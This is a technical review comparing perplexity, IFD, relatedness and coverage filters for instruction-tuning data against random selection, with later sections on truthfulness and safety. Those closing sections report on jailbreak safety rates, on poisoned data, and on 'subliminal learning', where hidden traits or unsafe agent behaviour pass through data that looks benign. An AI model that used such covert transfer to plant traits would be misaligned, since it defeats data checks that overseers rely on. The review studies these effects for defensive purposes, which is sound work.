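Filtering by response perplexity has no reliable advantage over random selection. Keeping the responses with the highest perplexity usually produces a worse model than a random sample of the same size. Keeping those with the lowest perplexity has sometimes helped, but the evidence comes from pools of 10,000 to 20,000 pairs. There is almost no evidence on whether filtering by semantic relatedness beats random selection, because the studies that compare selectors with a random baseline leave it out.

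### General instructions in small pools

Li and colleagues tested SCAR and several simpler selectors on two pools of 10,000 general instructions. The first pool came from Dolly, a human-written dataset, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the second. A quarter of the second pool was the model's own answers to Dolly instructions, a quarter was rewritten human answers, and the rest came from two methods of generating tasks, Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct. Evol-Instruct repeatedly rewrites an instruction to make it more complex.

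Llama 3 8B was tuned on each selection and evaluated by its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4. Tuning on the full pool gave a win rate of 2.34% for the human-written data and 3.64% for the machine-written data. "Random by cluster" means grouping similar pairs and choosing at random within each group.

| Selection | Human, 50% | Human, 25% | Human, 10% | Machine, 50% | Machine, 25% | Machine, 10% |
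|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.03 | 1.92 | 2.13 | 2.61 | 3.00 | 2.38 |
| Random by cluster | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.03 | 3.56 | 2.51 | 3.02 |
| Lowest perplexity | 1.74 | 2.12 | 2.51 | 4.17 | 4.04 | 4.54 |
| Highest IFD | 2.00 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 4.22 | 5.70 | 5.38 |
| Longest responses | 1.46 | 1.75 | 1.27 | 6.29 | 5.32 | 6.61 |

On the human-written pool, filtering by perplexity or IFD always gave a win rate within 0.4 points of random selection's. With the 2,500 test instructions the paper mentions, a win rate near 2% has a sampling error of up to about 0.3 points, so these differences are too small to mean much.

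Both filters appear to do much better on the machine-written pool, where choosing the lowest perplexity beat random selection by 1.0 to 2.2 points and choosing the highest IFD beat it by 1.6 to 3.0. But the random samples may have been unusually poor by chance. Every other selector in the study also beat random selection at 10% of the pool, including random choice by cluster, which should do only about as well. The random half of the pool also scored a full point below the whole pool.

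The filters may also have beaten random selection by picking a better source. Keeping the longest responses did best at two of the three sizes, and Li and colleagues note that this rule favours Evol-Instruct data, which makes up only about a quarter of a random sample. Selecting for high IFD also tends to favour long responses, so it could have benefited too. A random sample drawn only from the Evol-Instruct pairs would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

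### Larger pools and other benchmarks

Four other studies compare perplexity or IFD with random selection on larger pools. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, an early one, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) selected 6,000 pairs from each of two pools. The first pool combined the training data of the best open chat models of the time, and the second was lower in quality and more repetitive. They tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades on a ten-point scale.

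Ivison and colleagues used untrimmed versions of the datasets behind Tulu 2, an open instruction-tuned model. They averaged scores on seven benchmarks, six graded with standard answers or program tests and one with a judge model. In *SPICE*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept 10% of a mixed pool of mathematics, code and general instructions and averaged scores on eight benchmarks over three runs. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* used the official tuning data of Ling-mini-2.0, a 16-billion-parameter model, and averaged scores on four benchmarks over five runs.

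Scores in the table are comparable only within a row. A dash means that the study did not test the rule.

| Study and model | Pool | Pairs kept | Random | Highest perplexity | Middle perplexity | Highest IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, LLaMA 13B | 300,000 (better) | 6,000 | 5.84 | 4.06 | – | 5.91 |
| Liu and colleagues, LLaMA 13B | 100,000 (worse) | 6,000 | 4.93 | 1.89 | – | 2.46 |
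| Ivison and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 200,000 | 10,000 | 40.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 38.7 |
| Ivison and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 5.8 million | 10,000 | 40.7 | 30.4 | 38.9 | 35.8 |
| Ivison and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 5.8 million | 326,000 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2 7B | 97,500 | 10% | 55.5 | – | – | 55.4 |
| Chang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 97,500 | 10% | 30.1 | – | – | 30.0 |
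| *On Representation Redundancy*, Ling-mini-2.0 | 2.0 million | 70,000 | 82.58 | – | 81.87 | – |
| *On Representation Redundancy*, Ling-mini-2.0 | 2.0 million | 100,000 | 82.55 | – | 82.49 | – |

Only one filtered score in the table is higher than random selection's, by 0.07 on a ten-point scale. Selecting the highest-perplexity data scored far below random selection wherever it was tried. The middle band came closer but still scored lower in all five comparisons.

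None of these studies kept the responses with the lowest perplexity. That rule beat random selection in three of the four subjects Su and colleagues tested and in 10 of 24 comparisons on SCAR's coding pools, but those pools held at most 20,000 pairs. It is unclear whether the rule would do as well on a pool of millions of pairs.

Balancing a random sample across data sources can improve it without a scoring model. Two collections dominate the Tulu 2 pool, so a plain random sample consists mostly of their data. Ivison and colleagues also drew a "balanced" random sample, with equal numbers from every source until a source ran out. With 326,000 pairs, this raised the average from 44.5 to 47.5, a bigger improvement than any perplexity or IFD filter in the table achieved. When the data's sources are known, the balanced sample is therefore the better baseline for judging a filter.

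The best-performing method in that study, RDS+, uses cosine similarity to compare training pairs with sample questions and answers from the target tasks, rather than to compare an instruction with its own response. It turns each pair and each sample into a vector by taking a weighted average of the last-layer hidden states of the model about to be trained. It then cycles through the samples, each time adding the pair closest to the current sample. RDS+ averaged 50.5 with 10,000 pairs from the full pool and 50.9 with 326,000.

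RDS+ has an advantage over perplexity because it is given examples of what the model will be tested on. Ivison and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing those examples with prompts from Arena Hard, a separate benchmark of difficult user requests. The average barely fell, to 50.4. The same substitution worked badly with Llama 3.1 8B and the Tulu 3 data, where RDS+ scored 67.3 and random selection scored 74.6. *On Representation Redundancy* reports RDS+ averages of 82.60 and 82.28 on the Ling data, about the same as random selection.

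### Why random selection is hard to beat

Pandia and colleagues argue that random selection does well because it represents the whole pool. Scores of difficulty, they suggest, pick from a narrow part of it. They tested five such scores on three multiple-choice datasets about everyday and social situations, tuning Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of the data. One score was perplexity, with the highest values kept. The other four were:

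- *Confidence*: the average probability that the model gives the right answer over the course of training. The selector keeps the lowest values.
- *Variability*: how much that probability changes between passes over the data. The selector keeps the highest.
- *Variance of gradients*: how much an example's gradients change during training. The selector again keeps the highest.
- *Pointwise V-usable information*: how much the question helps to predict the answer, measured with two models, one tuned with the questions and one without. The selector keeps the lowest, which makes this a close relative of high IFD.

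Random selection was often as good as the best of these scores, and sometimes better. With both models, variability was the best difficulty score on one dataset and variance of gradients was the best on the other two.

To measure coverage, the researchers compare the subset with the full pool:

1. Run each pair through the untuned model and take the last layer's state at the final token as its embedding.
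2. Sort the embeddings into k clusters.
3. Compute the share of the full pool in each cluster, P(j), and the share of the subset in each cluster, Q(j).
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares.

The divergence compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(j) log [P(j) / M(j)] + ½ Σ Q(j) log [Q(j) / M(j)]

The divergence is zero when the selected data and the pool have the same share of pairs in each cluster, and it grows as those shares move apart. Suppose a pool is split evenly between two clusters, and a selector takes 90% of its pairs from the first. The average of the two distributions is 70% and 30%, and the divergence is about 0.15 bits. A selector that took half its pairs from each cluster would score zero, whichever pairs it chose within them. Because the result depends on the number of clusters, k, the researchers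 average it over many values of k and ten random seeds.

Random selection had the lowest average divergence from the pool for every dataset, model and subset size. Across methods and sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that matched the pool more closely tended to produce better models.

The correlation exaggerates how much coverage matters. It mixes subsets of different sizes, and a subset with 75% of the data will resemble the pool more closely and train a better model than one with 1%. Divergence and accuracy would therefore be correlated even if coverage made no difference among subsets of equal size. Pandia and colleagues also leave open whether coverage causes the better results.

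Their own selector tests the idea more directly by sorting the pool into as many clusters as there are pairs to select, then taking one random pair from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, it did about as well as random selection. They expected this, because a random sample of a fairly uniform dataset already covers it well.

Another test used 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, which span many subjects. The table gives results for OLMo 2 7B, which scored 62.2 on MMLU, 48.5 on BBH (a set of hard reasoning problems) and 45.9 on HumanEval after tuning on all 50,000.

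| Benchmark and selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, highest perplexity | 61.6 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
| MMLU, random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| MMLU, coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| BBH, highest perplexity | 11.5 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| BBH, random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| BBH, coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 |
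| HumanEval, highest perplexity | 6.5 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval, random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
| HumanEval, coverage | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |

Coverage beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied one and lost three, though most of its leads on MMLU and BBH were about a point or less. Selecting for highest perplexity won four, tied two and lost nine. Coverage has the best record overall. The abstract's claim that it outperforms all methods is too strong, because other selectors scored best in several of the 15 comparisons.

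The selector also over-represents rare kinds of example relative to the pool, because it takes one pair from each cluster, whether the cluster holds 100 similar pairs or two. Its success on Tulu 3 may therefore come from evening out the mix, as Ivison and colleagues' balanced random sample also does, rather than from matching the pool. Under either explanation, the result supports selecting for variety over difficulty.

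### Counting the cost of scoring

All of these comparisons give the filter its scoring for free. Yin and Rush instead put scoring and training under one limit:

C(train on S) + Σ C(score x) ≤ K

Here S is the selected subset, the sum runs over every example x in the pool, and K is the total compute available. A filter whose score takes more compute to calculate leaves less for training.

They tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a pool of about 100 million tokens. They estimate that scoring the pool for perplexity with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.53 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about a third of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on the whole pool once, but only about 3% of the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Scoring with a small embedding model takes 4.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 1% of one training pass for the 7-billion-parameter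 model. BM25, a search formula based on word counts, takes almost no compute.

The results reflect these differences in compute. With 7-billion-parameter models, BM25 and embeddings outperformed perplexity at the same total compute. Perplexity became more competitive at 13 billion parameters and overtook both at 70 billion. The often-quoted rule that the trained model should be about five times as large as the scoring model comes from a curve fitted to these results. It implies a trained model of about 35 billion parameters, a size the study didn't include.

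Yin and Rush tune the scoring model on examples of the target task, so each new task requires retuning the model and rescoring the data. Filtering by response perplexity under an untuned base model avoids this because the scores do not depend on the target task.

Li and colleagues measured that selecting from 10,000 examples on a laptop took 0.1 seconds at random and 4 seconds by response length. At the speeds they measured for perplexity on one A100 GPU, scoring Ivison and colleagues' 5.8 million pairs would take about 36 days with Llama 3 8B and 15 hours with GPT-2. A developer could finish sooner by dividing the work among many GPUs, but would pay the same total.

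Selecting for coverage also takes compute, because the selector has to run the model over the whole pool once, much as a perplexity filter does. RDS+ needs such a pass too, and Ivison and colleagues found that the gains justified the compute only when they selected about 326,000 pairs or more. For smaller training sets, they would have done better to use that compute to train on more random data.

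### Why the results disagree

Noise in the pool matters most when a filter keeps one extreme of the ranking. Suppose 1% of the pairs are broken and have the highest perplexities. A selector that keeps the top 10,000 of 200,000 pairs gets 2,000 broken ones, a fifth of its selection. If the pool grows to 5.8 million pairs, 58,000 are broken, and they fill the selection. This may be why highest perplexity and IFD both did worse when Ivison and colleagues enlarged the pool, while the middle band hardly changed. It would also explain why IFD matched random selection on Liu and colleagues' better pool but scored only half as much on the worse one.

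The amount of data selected also changes the result. With 1% of the Tulu 3 sample, or 500 examples, the model trained on the highest-perplexity examples scored 11.5 on BBH, compared with 47.4 for random selection. With 5%, the gap was less than two points.

Both scores are confounded with response length. Liu and colleagues found that their highest-perplexity examples typically had very short responses, which give the model little text to learn from. Choosing the longest responses scored 5.94 on the better pool and 5.65 on the worse one, above random selection on both. But selecting by length is no more reliable. In *On Representation Redundancy*, the longest responses averaged about 74, eight points below random selection, with most of the loss on BBH. Choosing the longest responses was also the worst method in the table for SCAR's human-written pool, but the best for its machine-written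 pool at two of the three sizes.

Whether IFD beats random selection can depend on the benchmark. Ivison and colleagues trained a model on 326,000 pairs selected by IFD. It scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, while random selection scored 33.9. On SQuAD, a reading test with short reference answers, IFD scored 17.0 and random selection 81.5. Averaged over every benchmark except AlpacaEval, IFD scored about 32 and random selection about 46.

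Ivison and colleagues attribute this to the sources each filter draws on most. They write that perplexity selected more data from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and that IFD selected more from FLAN, which has many short answers. But they also attribute IFD's high AlpacaEval score to its selecting more GPT-written data, which makes sense only if IFD selected more from ShareGPT and perplexity more from FLAN. In that case, the filters were largely choosing between chat data and short-answer tasks, and models scored higher on benchmarks that called for the style they were trained on.

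Few of these studies repeat their runs often enough to make small gaps reliable. Liu and colleagues report two scores for a model trained on 6,000 random pairs from the worse pool, 4.93 in one table and 4.34 in another. The 0.59 difference is larger than several of the paper's gaps between selectors. Ivison and colleagues average three runs for random selection but use a single run for each filter. Their largest gaps are probably real, but the middle band's two-point deficit is less certain.

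Different papers also test different kinds of perplexity. When Yin and Rush ignored the compute needed for scoring, perplexity came closest to the best method in their study, even though it did poorly in other studies. Their scoring model had already seen examples of the target task, and they kept the middle of the ranking for MMLU but the top for BBH. Ivison and colleagues scored the data with the original base model and applied each rule to every benchmark. Perplexity may be more useful when the scoring model has already seen examples of the target task.

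A 2025 study by Harada and colleagues, cited by Necula and colleagues, found that perplexity helps predict how well whole training sets work. This is a reason to compare candidate datasets by perplexity before training, but it doesn't justify sorting a single dataset by perplexity and keeping one end. Suppose that, of two datasets, the one with lower average perplexity produces the better model. Its lowest-perplexity examples could still be refusals and one-line answers, and a model trained only on those could be worse than a model trained on either full dataset.

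### The missing comparison between the two signals

None of these studies filtered the same pool by response perplexity and by instruction-response cosine similarity. Of the two signals, Li and colleagues included only perplexity among their baselines. The embedding methods that Ivison and colleagues and Yin and Rush tested don't compare a response with its own instruction. Necula and colleagues tested cosine similarity, but didn't include a perplexity filter or a random sample.

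A proper test could score every pair in one pool on both signals and divide the pool into four groups: likely and related, likely and unrelated, unlikely and related, and unlikely and unrelated. A developer would train on the same number of response tokens from each group. Comparing related with unrelated responses at the same level of perplexity would show whether cosine adds anything, and comparing likely with unlikely responses at the same level of cosine would show whether perplexity does.

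The test would also need a balanced random sample, a selection of the longest responses and several seeds for each. The result would also depend on the pool. Cosine similarity is good at detecting responses that belong to a different instruction, so a filter based on it is most likely to beat random selection when many pairs are mismatched. In an already cleaned pool, the filter might have little left to remove.

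## Do these filters make a model more truthful or safer?

There is little evidence that filtering by response perplexity or semantic relatedness alone makes a model more truthful or safer. Two related methods have more support. NOVA, a selector that favours material the model already knows, reduced false statements. Having a chat model rewrite its training responses in its own words preserved more of its refusals. Both take more computation than a simple score because the model has to generate text.

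A model can follow instructions well without being truthful or harmless. An invented biography can have the length and style the user asked for, and when a user asks for help with a crime, a detailed answer follows the instruction better than a refusal does. A higher win rate on AlpacaEval is therefore not evidence of truthfulness or safety.

Neither signal measures truth or harm directly. A popular myth can have lower perplexity than an obscure fact, and a wrong answer can have as high a cosine similarity to the question as a right one. A relatedness filter would tend to drop stock refusals but keep harmful answers, because they stay on topic. A low-perplexity filter would tend to keep stock refusals and any harmful answers that are easy to predict.

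### How NOVA estimates familiarity

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, start from earlier findings that models hallucinate more (state falsehoods as if they were facts) after training on knowledge they did not learn in pretraining. If so, even a correct response can be bad training data, because it may teach the model to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. NOVA tries to remove such pairs:

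1. Have the base model write ten answers to each instruction, with some randomness so that they can differ.
2. Measure how much the ten answers differ from one another. This estimates familiarity with the instruction.
3. Measure how many of them mean the same as the response in the dataset. This estimates familiarity with the response.
4. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 2 and rank the pairs, with the highest values first.
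5. Average this rank with one from a separate model that rates quality, and keep the top pairs.

Step 2 uses embeddings taken from the base model itself, namely its last-layer state at the final token of each answer. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the ten embeddings, which describes how widely they spread, the score is

F = ½ log det(Σ) + constant

and a lower value means more consistent answers. Suppose the embeddings had only two dimensions, with variances of 4 and 1 along their two main directions. The determinant would be 4 and the first term 0.69. If the variances fell to 0.4 and 0.1, the first term would fall to −1.61.

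The paper then replaces the log-determinant with the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues (the variances along its main directions), although the log-determinant equals the sum of their logarithms. Ten answers can't vary along all the thousands of dimensions of a real embedding, so some eigenvalues are zero and have no logarithm. The log-determinant formula therefore needs an adjustment before a program can use it.

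Step 3 uses a small model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other. The program then finds the cluster that best matches the dataset's response, and the score is that cluster's share of the ten answers. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Turkey?" and the model answers Istanbul seven times and Ankara three times. A training pair with the correct answer, Ankara, scores 0.3, while one with Istanbul scores 0.7. NOVA measures agreement with the model's own answers, so it can favour a falsehood that the model already tends to produce.

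Unlike plain perplexity, which depends on the exact wording of the response, NOVA counts sampled answers with the same meaning together. Unlike plain cosine, it never compares the instruction's embedding with the response's. It uses embeddings only to compare the model's own answers with each other, and it uses implication to compare those answers with the response. Implication should separate "Penguins can fly" from "Penguins cannot fly" much better than cosine does.

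The method favours short questions with one right answer. The most familiar Alpaca pair was a request for the opposite of "assured", with the response "Doubtful". The least familiar was a request for five songs for a summer party. Ten sampled playlists will hardly ever match the one in the dataset, even if the model can name every song on it.

### What NOVA changed

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B tuned on Alpaca-GPT-4. Every selector kept 5% of the pairs. The first results column gives the percentage of facts that were correct in biographies the model wrote, and the second gives its MT-Bench score for following instructions, out of 100.

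| Training data | Correct facts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Highest IFD | 46.7 | 65.0 |
| Quality rating only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Familiarity only | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| NOVA (familiarity and quality) | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| NOVA without step 2 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| NOVA without step 3 | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| NOVA with perplexity in step 2 | 48.4 | 62.2 |
| NOVA with an outside embedding model in step 2 | 49.8 | 63.9 |

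Selecting data by familiarity alone produced the most accurate model, but that model was by far the worst at following instructions. Selecting by quality alone had nearly the opposite effect. NOVA's combined ranking gives up some accuracy to keep the model useful. The model trained on NOVA's selection also beat the one trained on the full dataset in two other tests, scoring 87.7 against 82.6 on long factual answers and about 45 against 38 on answering from supplied documents.

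For the perplexity row, Si and colleagues averaged the perplexity of the model's own ten answers rather than measuring that of the response in the dataset, so the row does not test a response-perplexity filter. Likewise, they used the outside embedding model to compare the ten answers with each other, not the instruction with its response.

Training on less data may explain part of NOVA's gain. As the share of data rose from 5% to 15%, the percentage of correct facts fell from 50.5 to 46.9 with NOVA and from 46.7 to 42.9 with IFD. The comparison has no random subset, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improves from using fewer pairs alone. In SCAR's tests on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, scores also fell as the amount of data grew. Li and colleagues scored the answers by how closely their wording matched reference answers. OLMo 7B scored 33.90 after training on all 320,000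 pairs, 38.31 with 10,000 selected pairs and 40.39 with 2,500, again without a random baseline.

The model tuned on NOVA's selection also made fewer claims than the one tuned on IFD's, at 33.8 per biography against 39.2. Multiplying these counts by each model's accuracy gives roughly 17 true and 17 false claims with NOVA, and 18 true and 21 false with IFD. NOVA's advantage over IFD therefore came from making fewer false claims. Both models answered every request, so neither learned to say that it didn't know a person.

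### Keeping responses close to the model's own

Fine-tuning can make a model lose skills it already had and refuse harmful requests less often. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, suspected that this happens because the training responses differ too much from what the model would write. They gave a chat model each instruction with its reference answer, asked it to write its own response based on that answer, and trained it on those responses. For math problems, they used the reference answer instead whenever the model's response reached a different final answer.

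They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak (added text designed to get past its safety training). Before further tuning, 99.81% of its responses were safe without a jailbreak and 88.85% were safe with one. The table shows the percentages after tuning on the original or rewritten responses.

| Dataset | No jailbreak, original | No jailbreak, rewritten | Jailbreak, original | Jailbreak, rewritten |
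|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 82.12 | 87.12 | 54.81 | 65.58 |
| MagiCoder (code) | 96.73 | 97.88 | 83.65 | 88.65 |
| Alpaca | 86.54 | 96.15 | 52.69 | 86.15 |
| Dolly | 81.73 | 96.35 | 26.54 | 72.69 |
| LIMA | 81.35 | 94.42 | 58.08 | 78.08 |

Rewriting helped in every case, though the model tuned on rewritten GSM8K answers was still much less safe than the original model. Yang and colleagues judged safety by searching responses for keywords, a method that can misclassify them.

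These results don't show that a low-perplexity filter would preserve safety. The model wrote new responses instead of choosing among existing ones, and its safety training may have affected their content as well as their wording. GRAPE is closer to a filter because it chooses the most probable of several existing responses, but its tests measured ability rather than safety. Most selection studies also start from a base model, which has had little or no refusal training for a filter to preserve.

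Rewriting doesn't always produce likely responses either. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that rewriting depends heavily on the reference answers and can add high-perplexity quirks of style. It proposes using the model's confidence to choose which tokens to learn from. In a newer approach by Shenfeld and colleagues, described in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the model generates its responses during training, and a version of the same model that can see a demonstration acts as its teacher.

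### Leaving out the surprising tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested perplexity more directly in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They kept the original responses but excluded from the training loss any token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4. This removed about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens.

Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a small set of Python problems lowered its scores on mathematics, science and database tasks by an average of 35%. With the surprising tokens masked, the average changed by less than 2%. The model's Python score rose 3% with masking and fell 2% without it.

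In a control experiment with Gemma 2 2B, scores on the other tasks fell by 38.2% with no masking, 8.6% after masking a random quarter of the tokens and 7.9% after masking the most predictable quarter. They rose by 0.4% after masking the least predictable tokens. So most of the improvement didn't depend on which tokens were masked, and choosing the least predictable ones added the rest.

The ordinary training may also have been too aggressive, since it made both models worse at the task they were trained on. With a learning rate 200 times lower, Llama's decline on the other tasks shrank from 35% to 1.6%, and its Python score rose slightly. Masking still did better at that rate, but by only about three points. A developer could therefore avoid much of the forgetting by lowering the learning rate instead of changing the data.

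In the same study's safety test, Gemma refused 98.46% of harmful requests before tuning, 98.84% after ordinary tuning and 98.65% after tuning with masking, so masking had almost no damage to prevent. Wu and colleagues conclude that learning to code has little effect on safety, which fits the small losses from MagiCoder in the earlier study. But their safety table lists only 1.7% forgetting for Gemma after ordinary tuning, compared with 38% in the main results, so they may have tested a more lightly tuned version.

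### Toxicity and bias after selection

Li and colleagues checked whether selecting data with SCAR made models more toxic or biased, and the results were mixed. They ran a hate-speech detector on the models' responses to prompts about men and women. When they trained on the selected subset of human-written data instead of the full pool, the share of responses flagged as toxic fell from 0.97% to 0% for men and from 1.66% to 0.83% for women. With machine-written data, the share rose from 0.28% to 1.25% for men and from 1.66% to 2.50% for women.

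They also measured differences in how positively or negatively the models described groups such as professions, races and religions. Lower scores are better:

| Selection | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.42 | 0.75 |
| Lowest perplexity | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Highest IFD | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| SCAR | 2.33 | 0.22 |

Selecting for low perplexity looks better than random selection on one pool and worse on the other. The score adds the positive and negative differences before taking the absolute value, so two large differences in opposite directions can cancel out. These results are weak evidence that any of these selectors affects bias.

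### Harmful data that looks ordinary

Poisoned data is data that someone has altered to make a model misbehave. A perplexity filter can detect it only if the alteration makes the responses harder or easier to predict. The filter would catch garbled responses but might miss fluent ones that teach bad behaviour.

Data can also pass on a trait without any related content. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and kept only correctly formatted numbers. They then tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the sequences, and a control copy on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

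The copies often picked up the teacher's preference. In one test that used a politician instead of an animal, Qwen2.5 7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Qwen became less likely to name some of the animals.

Semantic relatedness can't reveal such a preference, because the numbers are unrelated in meaning to a politician or an animal. Perplexity might not reveal it either. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers of one teacher with an animal preference from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so the two sets had nearly the same statistics. A low-perplexity filter could also favour risky data. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the trait passed on in the original experiments only when teacher and student shared a base model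 or behaved alike, and text from a closely related model tends to have low perplexity.

The effect is fragile, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also usually faded when the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) differed between training and testing. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the original prompt and 19.9% with a different one, compared with 8.9% before tuning. But LoRA is common, and the selection experiments by Li and colleagues and by Necula and colleagues both used it.

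A filter's choice of examples might also pass on unsafe behaviour. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students picked up unsafe behaviour from cleaned records of agents carrying out tasks. Cleaning removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' records but almost none of the control teachers'. The paper suggests that the selection of surviving prompts might carry the trait. If so, a check of each record could approve them all and miss the pattern. Larger models still passed on the behaviour when most of their records survived, so the effect didn't require heavy filtering. Response perplexity and cosine similarity also score one pair at a time, so neither can detect a pattern that exists only across the whole dataset.
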